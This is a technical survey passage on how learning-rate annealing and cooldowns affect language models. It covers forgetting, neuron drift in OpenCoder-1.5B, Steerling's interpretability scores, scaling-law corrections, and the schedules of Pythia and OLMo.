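They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuned them on program code, and compared how much the pretraining loss rose when the models reached the same fine-tuning loss. Higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse, and so did shorter cooldowns. A cooldown lasting 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest they tried, 5%, led to the least forgetting. Higher peak rates and shorter cooldowns also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantization and Gaussian noise.

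The measured curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was lower in models trained at higher peak learning rates, as the approximation requires. But the approximation usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining or with high fine-tuning learning rates.

Watts and colleagues also found that forgetting grew with the length of pretraining in runs that all used a cosine schedule. The learning rate fell in every run, so the drop alone can't explain why the longer runs forgot more. But longer cosine runs also spend more steps at low rates, so these runs don't show whether tokens or learning rates cause overtraining.

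Flatter models' advantage after fine-tuning can be small. Yano and colleagues found that at one billion parameters, training at a constant rate raised the pretraining loss by 0.071 and improved the average score after fine-tuning by 0.3 points over the best alternative. At eight billion, it raised the loss by 0.127 and improved the score by 1.1 points. Still, a model with clearly worse pretraining loss scored slightly higher after the same kind of fine-tuning, which would be odd if it were merely a noisier copy of the annealed model.

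### A cleaner view or a different model?

One could still argue that annealing only removes noise, because a narrow crease may run along the valley floor. The loss √(x² + 0.01), for example, has a curvature of 10 at its minimum but less than 0.1 at x = 0.5. While noise keeps the weights out of the crease, the measured curvature is low. When the noise shrinks, the weights drop into the crease and the measured curvature rises, although the valley hasn't changed and the model has learned nothing new.

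Weight averaging can test for a crease, because the average of points on both sides of one should fall close to it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged checkpoints from their constant-rate run. The averages had higher loss than the annealed models at full precision but lower loss when stored in 3 bits, and their analysis suggests that averaging leads to flatter regions than annealing does. This is evidence against a crease, but it isn't conclusive, because an average that still contains some noise could miss a narrow crease. Whether or not there is a crease, an average can have nearly the same loss as an annealed model but different curvature.

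*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes a good case, at least for the loss, for the cleaner view that annealing uncovers what a model had already learned. It compares 135-million-parameter models trained with and without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so makes each step larger relative to them. The model with weight decay finished with the higher loss when the cooldown took up 10% of training, but with the lower loss when it took up 30%. The paper's explanation is that this model had learned more early on but also carried more noise, which the short cooldown didn't have time to remove. If so, a cooldown that is too short can rank two models in the wrong order.

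But the outcome also depends on the optimizer used for annealing. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. They did this once with the standard recipe and once with sharpness-aware minimization, which updates the weights using the gradient from a nearby point where the loss is higher. The two resulting models had almost the same average benchmark score, 43.2 and 42.9. But the sharpness-aware one lost 40% less of its performance under 4-bit quantization, and forgot 22% to 35% less on three of the four fine-tuning datasets. The choice of optimizer for this last stretch shouldn't have mattered so much if annealing only revealed a model that was already there.

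The cooldown removes noise, but it also moves the weights to a place where small changes do more damage, so the annealed model is not simply a cleaner view of the unannealed one. None of these experiments compared individual neurons or features before and after a cooldown, so they don't show that an unannealed checkpoint gives the wrong account of a mechanism. The most obvious risk is to measurements that work by disturbing the model. If deleting a neuron does more damage after the cooldown, the neuron may have become more important, or the model may have become more fragile. Deleting a neuron is a far bigger change than the noise in these experiments, however, so a model that is more sensitive to the noise isn't necessarily more sensitive to deletion. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are more directly at risk because they depend on how the loss responds to small changes in the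 weights.

To control for this, one can compare the neuron with others of similar size in the same checkpoint, since general fragility should affect them all. One can also compare annealed checkpoints only with each other. In the 160-million-parameter run, all the cooldowns ended with similar quantization damage, whether they had started at 12 billion tokens or at 82 billion. That damage seems to come mostly from the cooldown itself, so it would largely cancel out when comparing two annealed checkpoints, but not when comparing an annealed checkpoint with a raw one.

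## OpenCoder-1.5B: which neurons carry a function at a constant rate

In *Representational drift in a code model*, Piotr Wilam followed individual neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B through a long phase of training at a constant learning rate. The model was trained mostly on program code. Its learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, stayed at 0.0003 for about two trillion tokens, and then fell to 0.00001 over another 100 billion (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, *OpenCoder*, 2024).

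Wilam examined 35 checkpoints from the main run, saved between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion tokens, and 24 from a cooldown branch that ran from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion. The earliest checkpoint, at step 1,000, strictly belongs to the warmup. The neurons responsible for a piece of Python never stopped changing, even after the model had learned it, although they had been expected to settle eventually.

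### Carriers and twins

Wilam calls a named piece of Python a construct. Examples are the "for" loop, the list comprehension and the built-in function "len". The study covers 169 of them. For each one, Wilam generated 720 prompts that use the construct and 720 in which the same word plays another role, for example inside a comment. Each neuron then gets a score:

score = average of z where the construct is in use − average of z where only the word appears

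Here z is the neuron's activity in units of its usual spread on other code. The subtraction removes neurons that respond to the word alone. The model has 24 layers with 6,144 such neurons each, or 147,456 in total. The construct's carriers are the 5% with the highest scores, which is 7,373 neurons.

Even for the same model, the list of neurons depends somewhat on the prompts. To measure this, Wilam generated all the prompts twice, with the same core pieces of code in different surroundings. At any trained checkpoint, the lists from the two sets share about 84% of their neurons, while two random lists would share 5%. A turnover of 16% between checkpoints is therefore no evidence that the model changed, so Wilam counts only turnover above that level.

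The twins measure noise from the prompts, but not from training. Two checkpoints on opposite sides of the valley could differ by much more than 16% even if the model had learned nothing in between. The excess turnover therefore mixes training noise with lasting change.

### The predictions settle early

Python's grammar largely determines the next token at some positions, such as the colon required after "for x in y". Wilam found such positions for 16 constructs and tracked 24 loss series at them. Between 4.19 and 84 billion training tokens, the loss fell in 15 series, stayed flat in 6 and rose in 3. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed flat in 20 and rose in 4.

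There was little left to learn at these positions. Where the grammar allows only one token, the loss was about 0.09 nats. After "for x", where more than one continuation is possible, it was 0.55 to 0.59 nats. A predictor using the exact frequency of each continuation in the prompts would have a loss of 0.571 nats. The model's overall loss on its training text kept falling.

Wilam also used a linear readout of the neurons' activity to detect whether a construct was in use. Its median accuracy was at least 99.8% at each of the three trained checkpoints tested.

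### The model relies on whichever neurons are current

Wilam tested whether the carriers matter by removing them and comparing the rise in loss at the grammar-determined positions with the rise from removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| | 4.19 billion tokens | 84 billion | 2.03 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median extra loss, in nats | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
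| Constructs with extra loss above zero | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Constructs whose carriers beat all 320 random sets | 2 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The carriers clearly matter as a group, and the model seems to rely on them more as training goes on. But the intervals for the last two columns overlap almost completely, so the later increase is much less certain than it looks from the medians. The size of the effect also depends on how one standardises the neurons' activity, and another choice gives 0.73 nats at the end.

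Comparing carriers with random sets of neurons doesn't fully correct for a model becoming more fragile. If every deletion did twice as much damage as before, the difference between carriers and random neurons would also double. This probably matters less at a constant learning rate than across a cooldown.

Wilam also took the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens and removed them from the final model. Only 14% of them were still on the final list, hardly more than the 13% that two different constructs typically share. Removing them did 0.14 nats more damage than removing a random set, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so they may have been no more important than random neurons by then. Removing the final model's own carriers did 0.28 nats more damage than removing the old ones.

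### The list keeps changing

The turnover between two checkpoints depends on how far apart they are, so Wilam compared pairs with similar gaps. These are the medians after subtracting the twins' 16%:

| Gap between checkpoints | Period | Excess turnover at its start | At its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | first 84 billion tokens | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | rest of training | 0.40 | 0.30 |
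| 50,000–100,000 steps | rest of training | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The change slows down but doesn't stop. Near the end of the run, almost half of a construct's list changes over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, which is about 5% of the run. That is roughly 3,400 neurons, of which about 1,200 would differ anyway because of the prompts.

The result doesn't depend on the 5% cutoff, although that cutoff is arbitrary and about a third of the neurons that leave a list only just miss it. Wilam tried six cutoffs, with lists from 744 to 14,424 neurons, and no construct's list settled under any of them. The full set of scores kept changing too.

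Wilam tested whether the method could find a settling date by inserting artificial stops into the data, some sudden and some gradual. The method detected over 99% of the sudden stops, whatever their date, and nearly all the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens. It missed every gradual stop at a trillion tokens or later, so some carriers may have been slowly approaching a fixed list when the run ended.

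### Noise around a moving average

When a neuron left a construct's list between neighbouring checkpoints, it returned at a later checkpoint 57% of the time. Comparable neurons that were off the list at the same time joined it later only 17% of the time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Most of these departures were real changes in the model, since in 92.5% of them the neuron's score fell by more than the difference between its two twin scores.

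The full lists of neurons never recurred. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the list at every checkpoint was most similar to the list at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of suitable neurons from which the model uses a changing sample.

Neuroscientists call it representational drift when the neurons that respond to something change while performance stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) distinguishes this from noise around a fixed average. OpenCoder seems to show both. Some neurons leave the list and return, which looks like noise around an average, but the lists also grow steadily less similar to older ones, which suggests that the average itself moves.

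If so, a cooldown or an average of checkpoints might remove some of the noise, but it couldn't recover a permanent list of neurons, because there wouldn't be one. When neurons are absent from the list for 10,000 steps, averaging over a few hundred steps would probably do little even to reduce the noise.

The weights moved in a similar way. With an optimizer like Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If successive steps were independent, D steps would move it by about η√D, or 0.0003 × 158 = 0.047 for 25,000 steps. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved 65% of the predicted distance over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training, and 30% late in training. The steps increasingly cancelled out, as if the weights were confined to a shrinking region. The carriers' weights moved about as far as those of other neurons.

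The slowdown may also have happened because the weight matrices grew by 81% to 89% over the run. By the end, a step of the same size changed a matrix by only a little more than half as much, relative to its size. The constant learning rate may therefore have been falling throughout the run relative to the size of the weights, but showing that this slowed the carriers would require a separate experiment.

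### The cooldown branch

On the branch, the neurons carrying each of the 169 constructs changed more slowly over an equal number of steps. Some predictions also improved. Of the 23 loss series that Wilam could compare with the main run, 7 ended below their constant-rate floor by more than the noise.

It is tempting to credit the learning rate, but the training data changed at the same moment. Huang and colleagues took 84% of the cooldown data from the original mixture. Another 12% was algorithmic code, which they selected with keywords such as "leetcode" and "def solution", and nearly 4% was synthetic code and textbook-style explanation. These additions contain many short, self-contained functions, which could improve the prediction of basic Python grammar at any learning rate. (They also describe the cooldown as following the full two trillion tokens, which doesn't match a branch that starts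 at 1.57 trillion.)

Slower change would be weak evidence of settling even if the data had stayed the same, because the learning rate is thirty times lower by the end of the cooldown and the weights can't move far. A more interesting comparison is between the carriers in the annealed model and those in an unannealed model with the same amount of training. That requires a constant-rate checkpoint from about 1.67 trillion tokens, but the study has none between 1.5 and 1.9 trillion.

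Wilam's original rule for dating when a construct settled almost led to a false result on the branch. Under that rule, a construct had settled once a checkpoint shared at least 70% of its carriers with a later one and the figure stayed above 70% from then on. The branch adds only 6% to the training before it, so its checkpoints are close together and their lists overlap a lot anyway. Nearly every comparison was above 70% from the start, so the rule gave all 169 constructs the same settling date, the first checkpoint of the cooldown.

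The main run had a milder version of the problem. 61% of a construct's carriers at one checkpoint were also its carriers at a checkpoint 1.56 times as far into training, compared with 72% at a checkpoint 1.25 times as far. Near the end of the run, only the closer comparison was possible, and twelve constructs appeared to settle together at 1.527 trillion tokens.

The corrected rule requires the overlap to start below the threshold, cross it and stay above it for at least two more checkpoints. Two ways of choosing the comparison checkpoint also have to agree. No settling date met these requirements. Wilam made the corrections after seeing the data, which is less worrying because the hypothesis failed under them.

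### Drift from gradient noise

Of the five possible causes Wilam considers, gradient noise has the most developed theory. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses it mathematically. The analysis was meant to explain experiments on the part of the brain that processes smells. There, the set of neurons that responds to an odour changes over days, although the animal still recognises the odour, and it changes more slowly for familiar odours.

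Their network has two layers of weights, U and W, and no other operations:

output = W · U · x

U turns the input x into the activity of the hidden neurons, and W turns that activity into the output. The network is trained on one example at a time to reproduce its input, with a penalty γ on large weights. If U is changed to rotate the hidden activity and W is changed to undo the rotation, the output and the penalty stay the same. The best solutions therefore form a continuous surface, and moving along it changes the hidden neurons' activity but not the network's output.

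Drift then arises in three steps:

- Gradient noise pushes the weights off the surface, and the gradient pulls them back. As in the noisy quadratic, the displacement settles at a variance proportional to the learning rate η.
- Exactly on the surface, the gradient from a single example has no component along it. Off the surface it does, in proportion to the displacement.
- Nothing pulls the weights back along the surface, so these sideways movements add up to a random walk.

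The square of a sideways movement is proportional to η² times the variance of the displacement, which is itself proportional to η. The drift therefore depends on the cube of the learning rate. For random Gaussian inputs with n dimensions, the hidden activity for a given input changes direction at a rate of

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)) per step

Lowering the learning rate tenfold slows the drift a thousandfold. A cooldown would nearly stop the drift and remove the noise around the surface, but it would leave the weights wherever on the surface they had drifted to. If OpenCoder worked like this, cooldown branches from two checkpoints far apart in training would still have different neurons carrying the function.

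The theory fits OpenCoder only in part. It predicts that drift continues at the same speed while the learning rate is constant, but OpenCoder's carriers slowed down. It also predicts slower drift for frequent inputs, but Wilam found no such pattern at any checkpoint. The median rank correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of carriers it kept was −0.07. Wilam concludes that noise can explain why the carriers move, but not how the movement changes over time. The theory covers a linear network with plain SGD, so these mismatches aren't very surprising.

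### The other candidates

Another possibility is that new learning displaces the carriers, because other constructs need the same neurons. Constructs did lose slightly more carriers when the other constructs' lists were growing more, but this is weak support (a rank correlation of 0.09). Neurons on many lists also changed the least, and if constructs were competing for neurons, those neurons should have changed the most.

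A neuron might also gradually broaden to related constructs while its original response fades, an idea from work on vision models. But neurons leaving a list moved towards constructs that shared a token with the old one only 0.65 to 0.86 times as often as chance would suggest, when pairs of constructs that often appear in the same prompts were left out. With those pairs included, the figure was 1.4 to 1.8 because of the prompts themselves. Prompts for "for" loops often contain "range", for example, so neurons for "range" got onto the list for "for".

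Weight decay could move the weights even where the gradient is zero. OpenCoder's release doesn't include the weight decay setting. At the usual setting the effect would be small, and the measured weights grew, whereas weight decay shrinks weights. Wilam doesn't think weight decay drives the change, but can't rule out that it contributes.

Wilam favours the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves among them. This fits the stable readout, the old carriers' loss of function and the returning neurons. Nothing in the data counts against it, but that is partly because it predicts so little, including neither how fast the carriers should change nor why they should slow down. It is also compatible with gradient noise, which would cause the movement while the set of equivalent solutions limits where it can go.

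That set can be very large. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the best solutions for two-layer linear networks. In one example, they chose the weights so that the hidden activity for the items in a task formed the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers. In the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights, however, the task determines how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs.

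But even these solutions don't determine which neurons do what, because the hidden activity can still rotate as a whole. Training at a high constant rate keeps disturbing the weights, so it may favour this kind of solution. If it does, the similarities between the hidden activity for different inputs should be more consistent across checkpoints than the lists of neurons that carry a function.

To separate the causes, Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once at a constant learning rate and once at a falling one, with checkpoints early enough to see the carriers form. Wilam calls this the decisive experiment. In the existing run, the amount left to learn shrank while the learning rate stayed the same, and when the rate fell, the data changed too. Testing only whether an unannealed snapshot gives the wrong carriers would take less compute. It would need a pair of runs like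 GPT-2's, one annealed and one not, from the same checkpoint and on the same text.

### Neurons that last longer

Other studies have found more persistence. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how Pythia models, a series with many public checkpoints, make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The one-billion-parameter model got 99% of the test pairs right by step 2,000 and 95% at the end, step 143,000. Two attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, contributed most early on, but by step 18,000 a different head had become the most important. The neurons changed less, and 18 of the 21 that mattered most for the subject at step 18,000 were still in the equivalent group at the end.

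Yao and colleagues chose these few neurons for their effect on one behaviour, while Wilam's lists contain thousands that merely respond strongly. Perhaps the few neurons that cause a behaviour stay the same while many of the others that respond strongly change. But Pythia's learning rate also fell throughout training, which may have slowed the turnover.

Choosing neurons by their effect doesn't always produce a stable list. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, ranked neurons by how much they helped a model predict 906 facts and word relations. In OLMo-7B, the overlap between the top 1% at consecutive checkpoints peaked at 10.2% and later fell to 4.9%. Overlap here is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, so at 10.2% each list shares about 19% of its members with the other. The overlap reached 44.2% in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts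 model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Without anything like Wilam's twins, it is hard to know how much of the difference is measurement noise.

Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can also make neurons look more stable than they are. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked OLMoE's neurons by the size of their contribution to each layer's output. The median rank correlation was 0.94 between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints but 0.34 between the first and the last. The rankings hardly changed during most of the training after pretraining.

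*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses another definition of persistence: whether a neuron continues to have a close counterpart in separately trained copies of the model. More than 80% of the neurons that had such a counterpart still had one 200,000 steps later. These neurons were already unusually consistent, so we can infer little about the rest from them. Crosscoder studies, which track learned features instead of neurons, also report that features consolidate during training.

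### What one unannealed checkpoint can support

Someone studying a single OpenCoder checkpoint from any time after the first 4% of training would have correctly concluded that the model predicts grammar-determined tokens about as well as it ever would at that learning rate, although the loss on a few of these tokens fell further on the branch. They would also have been right that a linear readout can detect each construct, and that the neurons responding most to a construct matter for predicting what follows it. High readout accuracy at each checkpoint doesn't mean that the same readout works for all of them, so a readout fitted to this checkpoint might fail on another.

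A list of neurons made from that checkpoint would have been accurate at the time but substantially out of date 30,000 steps later. A claim such as "these neurons detect 'for' loops in OpenCoder" therefore needs to specify the checkpoint. Anyone using a tool that monitors or edits particular neurons has to locate them again in the released model. Annealing the checkpoint first might give a cleaner list, but there is no evidence yet that the list would stay accurate for longer.

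## Steerling: interpretability scores before and after annealing

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports four interpretability scores for the same checkpoints before and after annealing, with the dataset unchanged. The team took these measurements while developing Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Three of the scores hardly moved, and one fell by a factor of 3 to 10. At least one other setting changed along with the learning rate, so the cause of the fall is uncertain.

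### Known and unknown concepts

Steerling is a diffusion language model. Instead of predicting one token after another, it learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64. Just before its output layer, it splits the internal activity for each token, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k comes from the known head. It is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 concepts that Guide Labs named in advance. An automatic annotator labelled the training text with these concepts, and the known head learns to detect them.
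- u comes from the unknown head. It is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model forms during training and that have no names.
- ε is whatever the two heads leave out.

The output layer is linear, so the score it gives each possible token is exactly the sum of what k, u and ε contribute.

Wilam had to locate the neurons carrying a function again at every OpenCoder checkpoint. Steerling's design avoids this problem because a known concept keeps the same place in the model and the same label throughout training. But the labels may also keep the concepts stable, so features in an ordinary model could change more during a cooldown than Steerling's concepts do.

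### The four scores

- **Concept Loss** measures how well the known head detects concepts. If a concept's activity at token t is k(t), the model's probability that it occurs somewhere in a passage is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − k(t)). The score is the cross-entropy between this probability and the label, averaged over concepts and passages. Lower is better.
- **Concept Independence Loss** measures how much k and u overlap. It adds up the squared covariances between every component of k and every component of u, then scales the total by the model's width and the number of tokens. It is zero if the two have no linear relationship, so lower is better.
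- **Concept Contribution** is the share of a prediction that passes through the concepts. If K, U and E are the contributions of k, u and ε to a token's output score, it equals (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|). Higher is better.
- **Known Concept Alignment** measures whether a concept's vector means what its label says. Another language model looks at the tokens that the vector promotes most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the concept's name and description. Higher is better.

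### Three stable scores and one that fell

The checkpoints come from a scaling study with four compute budgets, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations. At each budget, Madsen and colleagues trained four to six model sizes, using fewer tokens for larger models. They used a WSD schedule and annealed each checkpoint separately, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training.

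The table also gives scores for the full Steerling-8B, which trained on 1.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and then on another 150 billion while the rate fell to zero. The second stage also changed the data and much else, so this comparison is weaker evidence of what lowering the rate does.

| Score | Small models, before and after annealing | Steerling-8B, before and after its last stage |
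|---|---|---|
| Concept Loss | changed by at most 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| Concept Contribution | changed by at most 0.02 | 0.851 → 0.876 |
| Known Concept Alignment | nearly unchanged | 3.73 → 3.77 |
| Concept Independence Loss | 30–80 → 5–20 | 1.91 → 1.55 |

A change of 0.02 is small for Concept Contribution, which runs from 0 to 1. But Concept Loss scores are only around 0.002 or 0.003, so a bound of 0.02 on their change is almost uninformative.

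The alignment score stayed stable, which is more reassuring. It depends only on the weights, through the tokens that each concept's vector promotes, and the noise of the constant-rate phase evidently hadn't scrambled those tokens. This is evidence that the concepts kept their meaning, but their directions may have changed, because a vector can move a good deal and still promote words about the same topic.

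Both the level of Concept Independence Loss and its trend with compute changed after annealing. In the annealed models, the loss falls with compute C roughly as C^(−0.217), so it halves over the study's 31-fold range of compute. The unannealed scores varied by a factor of almost three, enough to hide a trend of that size. After annealing, a power law in compute explained about 80% of the variation between checkpoints.

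Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents cleaner separation between the two sets of concepts in larger models as one of its main findings. A researcher who had only the raw checkpoints might have concluded that larger training runs don't improve this separation. A trend that is missing from unannealed checkpoints may still appear in the annealed models.

The score may have been so noisy because it adds up squared covariances. If the true covariance between two components is 0.1, and training noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average covariance is still 0.1 because the errors cancel. But the average square rises from 0.01 to 0.05, because squared errors are never negative and so can't cancel. Noise in the weights would therefore inflate this score, whereas it would change a list of a vector's top tokens only if it were strong enough to reorder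 them. If this explanation is right, other measurements that add up squares of small numbers are also likely to come out too high on unannealed checkpoints.

### The best model size

Annealing also seems to have changed *a*, the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups had disagreed about this exponent. For each compute budget, Madsen and colleagues fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size and took the size at its lowest point as the best.

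The paper's text and table give different values for the exponent *a* after annealing. In the text, *a* rises from 0.574 before annealing to 0.686 after it, so the best models are larger than the unannealed losses suggest. In the table, *a* falls from 0.574 to 0.503, which would make them smaller. The revised version of November 2026 still has the discrepancy. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 53 times larger at an exponent of 0.574, 114 times larger at 0.686 and 32 times larger at 0.503.

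The text and the tables also give slightly different values for the share of variation explained for Concept Independence Loss (0.79 and 0.801) and the slope of the alignment trend (0.437 and 0.449). Perhaps someone reran the analysis and updated only the text or only the tables.

A separate fit in the paper slightly supports 0.686. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times tokens, so the exponents for model size and tokens should add up to about 1. The fit gives a token exponent of 0.374 for these models, which implies about 0.63 for model size, but its 90% interval is wide enough to allow either value.

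Annealing may also have changed the exponent by less than the shift reported in either version, because each exponent is estimated from only four budgets. For the same diffusion models without concept heads, the exponent's 90% interval is 0.541 to 0.707, which is wider than either reported shift. Comparing the same checkpoints before and after annealing should remove some of this error, but probably not all.

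### One correction for every checkpoint

A popular shortcut is to measure annealing's typical gain once and apply it to every checkpoint, which saves the compute of annealing a branch from each one. This fails if there is any real shift, in either direction.

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, made the case for this. They needed 510 runs to compare different kinds of diffusion model, and annealing would have required a separate cooldown for every training length. In tests on models of 25 and 85 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of training lowered the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% interval of ±0.138 percentage points. The best batch size and learning rate stayed about the same. They concluded that scaling laws "can safely be estimated without learning rate annealing", with the 2.45% taken off at the end.

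If annealing lowers every loss by the same percentage or the same number of nats, the best model size doesn't change, because the parabola's lowest point stays at the same size. Annealing can move that point only if it helps some sizes more than others. To change the exponent, it must also shift the best size by different proportions at different compute budgets.

The imbalance can be small, because the loss changes little near the best size. Let x be the number of doublings above the best size, and suppose that the unannealed loss is

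3.5 + 0.02x²

A model twice or half the best size is then only 0.02 nats worse. Suppose also that annealing lowers the loss by 0.08 + 0.01x, so that each doubling of the model adds 0.01 nats to the gain. The annealed loss is

3.42 + 0.02x² − 0.01x

which is lowest at x = 0.25. The best model is now 19% larger, although a constant correction of 0.08 nats would have been off by just 0.01 for a model twice the original best size.

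In the Steerling study, annealing changed the lowest loss at each compute budget by at most 0.11 nats and barely changed the exponent for how that loss falls with compute (−0.073 before, −0.072 after). The shortcut of using a constant correction would therefore have predicted the best model's loss quite well, but it might have chosen the wrong size for that model.

It is unclear how often the gain depends on model size. Von Rütte and colleagues found the same 2.45% in models of 3 and 10 billion parameters, a wide range and good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on size in their kind of model. However, they estimated the unannealed losses at both sizes by extrapolating the loss curves from before the cooldown. In ordinary language models, Porian's group found that annealing hardly changed the best model size.

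*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) gives a formula for models that learn from both text and image captions, in which the gain from annealing is proportional to a power of model size. The exponent is about zero for the loss on captions, so one constant would work for every size, although the gain still depends slightly on the mix of data. For the loss on text, however, the gain increases with model size. A correction that works for one measurement may therefore fail for another, even within the same set of models.

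### Settings that changed with the learning rate

Lowering the rate was only part of what Madsen and colleagues did in the anneal. They also moved the concept heads from their training settings to the ones that the finished model uses:

- During the constant-rate phase, the model used the correct labels instead of the known head's own predictions half of the time, a practice called teacher forcing. During the anneal, this share fell to zero.
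- A similar setting for the unknown head went from 0.5 to 1. By the paper's definition, this means always replacing the head's output with an ideal value, but the appendix describes it as relying fully on the head.
- The anneal limited each prediction to the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts, which is called top-k sparsification. Before that, the known limit was 16 and the unknown head had none.

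The fall in Concept Independence Loss therefore can't be attributed to the learning rate. Training settings such as masking and teacher forcing can change the scores a lot on their own. In Steerling-8B's long constant-rate phase, Concept Independence Loss stayed low for two thirds of training and then rose sharply to about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavier masking of the text combined with less teacher forcing. In a smaller experiment, two runs differed only in how far they reduced teacher forcing of the known head. Known Concept Alignment reached about 3.7 in the run that stopped at half, but stalled near 2.6 in the run that went to zero.

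Removing teacher forcing seems unlikely to have caused the fall in the small models if reducing it raised the overlap in Steerling-8B. The extra training is also too short to matter much. A cooldown over the last 20% of training increases the number of tokens seen by a quarter, which would lower the score by about 5% according to the fitted trend.

Sparsification is a more serious alternative explanation for the fall in Concept Independence Loss. The score depends on how large k and u are, as well as on how closely they are related. If u shrinks to half its size and nothing else changes, the score falls to a quarter. Shrinking u by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 would explain the whole fall, and cutting it from 101,196 possible concepts to 128 might well shrink it that much.

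Steerling-8B's last stage also lowered the learning rate to zero and introduced the limit of 128, but the score fell by only 19%, so neither change reliably produces a large fall. The comparison is loose because that stage also had different data, different masking and an additional penalty for overlap.

The same confound affects the best model size. Concept heads make up about 89% of the parameters in the study's smallest models and about 7% in a three-billion-parameter model. New settings for these heads could easily change the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which would shift the best size even at a constant learning rate. Whatever caused the shift, a constant correction would still be wrong for models like Steerling. But the shift is weak evidence against using a constant correction for models without concept heads, including those of von Rütte's group.

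### A cleaner comparison

A controlled experiment would train four branches from the same constant-rate checkpoint, on the same text and for the same number of tokens. Two would keep the learning rate constant and two would lower it to zero. In each pair, one branch would use the old teacher-forcing and sparsification settings and the other would use the new ones. Comparing branches with the same settings would isolate the effect of the learning rate, provided all four were scored with the same concept limits.

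The best model size can be checked more simply, because the scaling study included diffusion models without concept heads, which have no such settings to change. Fitting the exponent to their losses before and after annealing would test the constant correction directly.

Without any further training, one could first rescore the unannealed checkpoints on Concept Independence Loss with only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts switched on. If the score dropped from 30–80 to near 5–20, the sparsification would explain most of the fall. If it stayed high, the learning rate would be a much more likely cause, although the score might also stay high because the model needs training to adapt to these limits.

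## Pythia and OLMo: geometry and features when the rate falls throughout

Steerling's checkpoints came in pairs, one from before annealing and one from after. Most research on how language models develop lacks such pairs and relies largely on two series with many public checkpoints, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. In both, the learning rate fell for almost all of training, so a change late in a run may come from what the model learned or from the lower rate.

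### Partly annealed checkpoints

A cosine schedule anneals the model gradually, at a pace that depends on the planned length of the run. If two runs have the same peak rate and both end at zero, but one is twice as long, then halfway through the shorter run its rate is 50% of the peak, while the longer run's rate at the same step is still 85%. Checkpoints saved at that step have trained on the same amount of text but have different amounts of noise. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the partial decay of intermediate checkpoints as one reason for choosing WSD instead.

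Researchers sometimes correct for this. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) compares what different Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints learn from further training, using one fixed learning rate for all the checkpoints of a model. That equalises the rate during the experiment, but the later checkpoints still start with less noise.

The exact schedules differ more than one might expect:

- **Pythia** has a warmup of 1,430 steps and then a cosine that ends at step 143,000. According to *Pythia* (2023), all models in the current version stop at 10% of the peak rate, so even the finished models never had a full anneal. In the version that EleutherAI replaced in March 2023, the 6.9B and 12B models went down to zero. Other settings changed too, so comparing the versions doesn't isolate the final rate.
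- **The first OLMo models** used a straight line. *OLMo* (2024) describes a warmup of 5,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens, and then a linear fall to a tenth of the peak.
- **OLMo 2** used a cosine for its main stage. Mo and colleagues list a fall from 0.0009 to 0.00009 for the 13B model, and then a linear fall to zero. The 1B model was still at 18.6% of its peak when the main stage ended, as Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, report.

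By the cosine formula, Pythia's rate is 95% of its peak at about step 23,000 and 57% at step 70,000.

### Effective rank and the final rate

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on how the final learning rate affects a model's geometry. The paper mainly studies the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one row per token and scores each token by taking the dot product of its row with the model's last hidden state.

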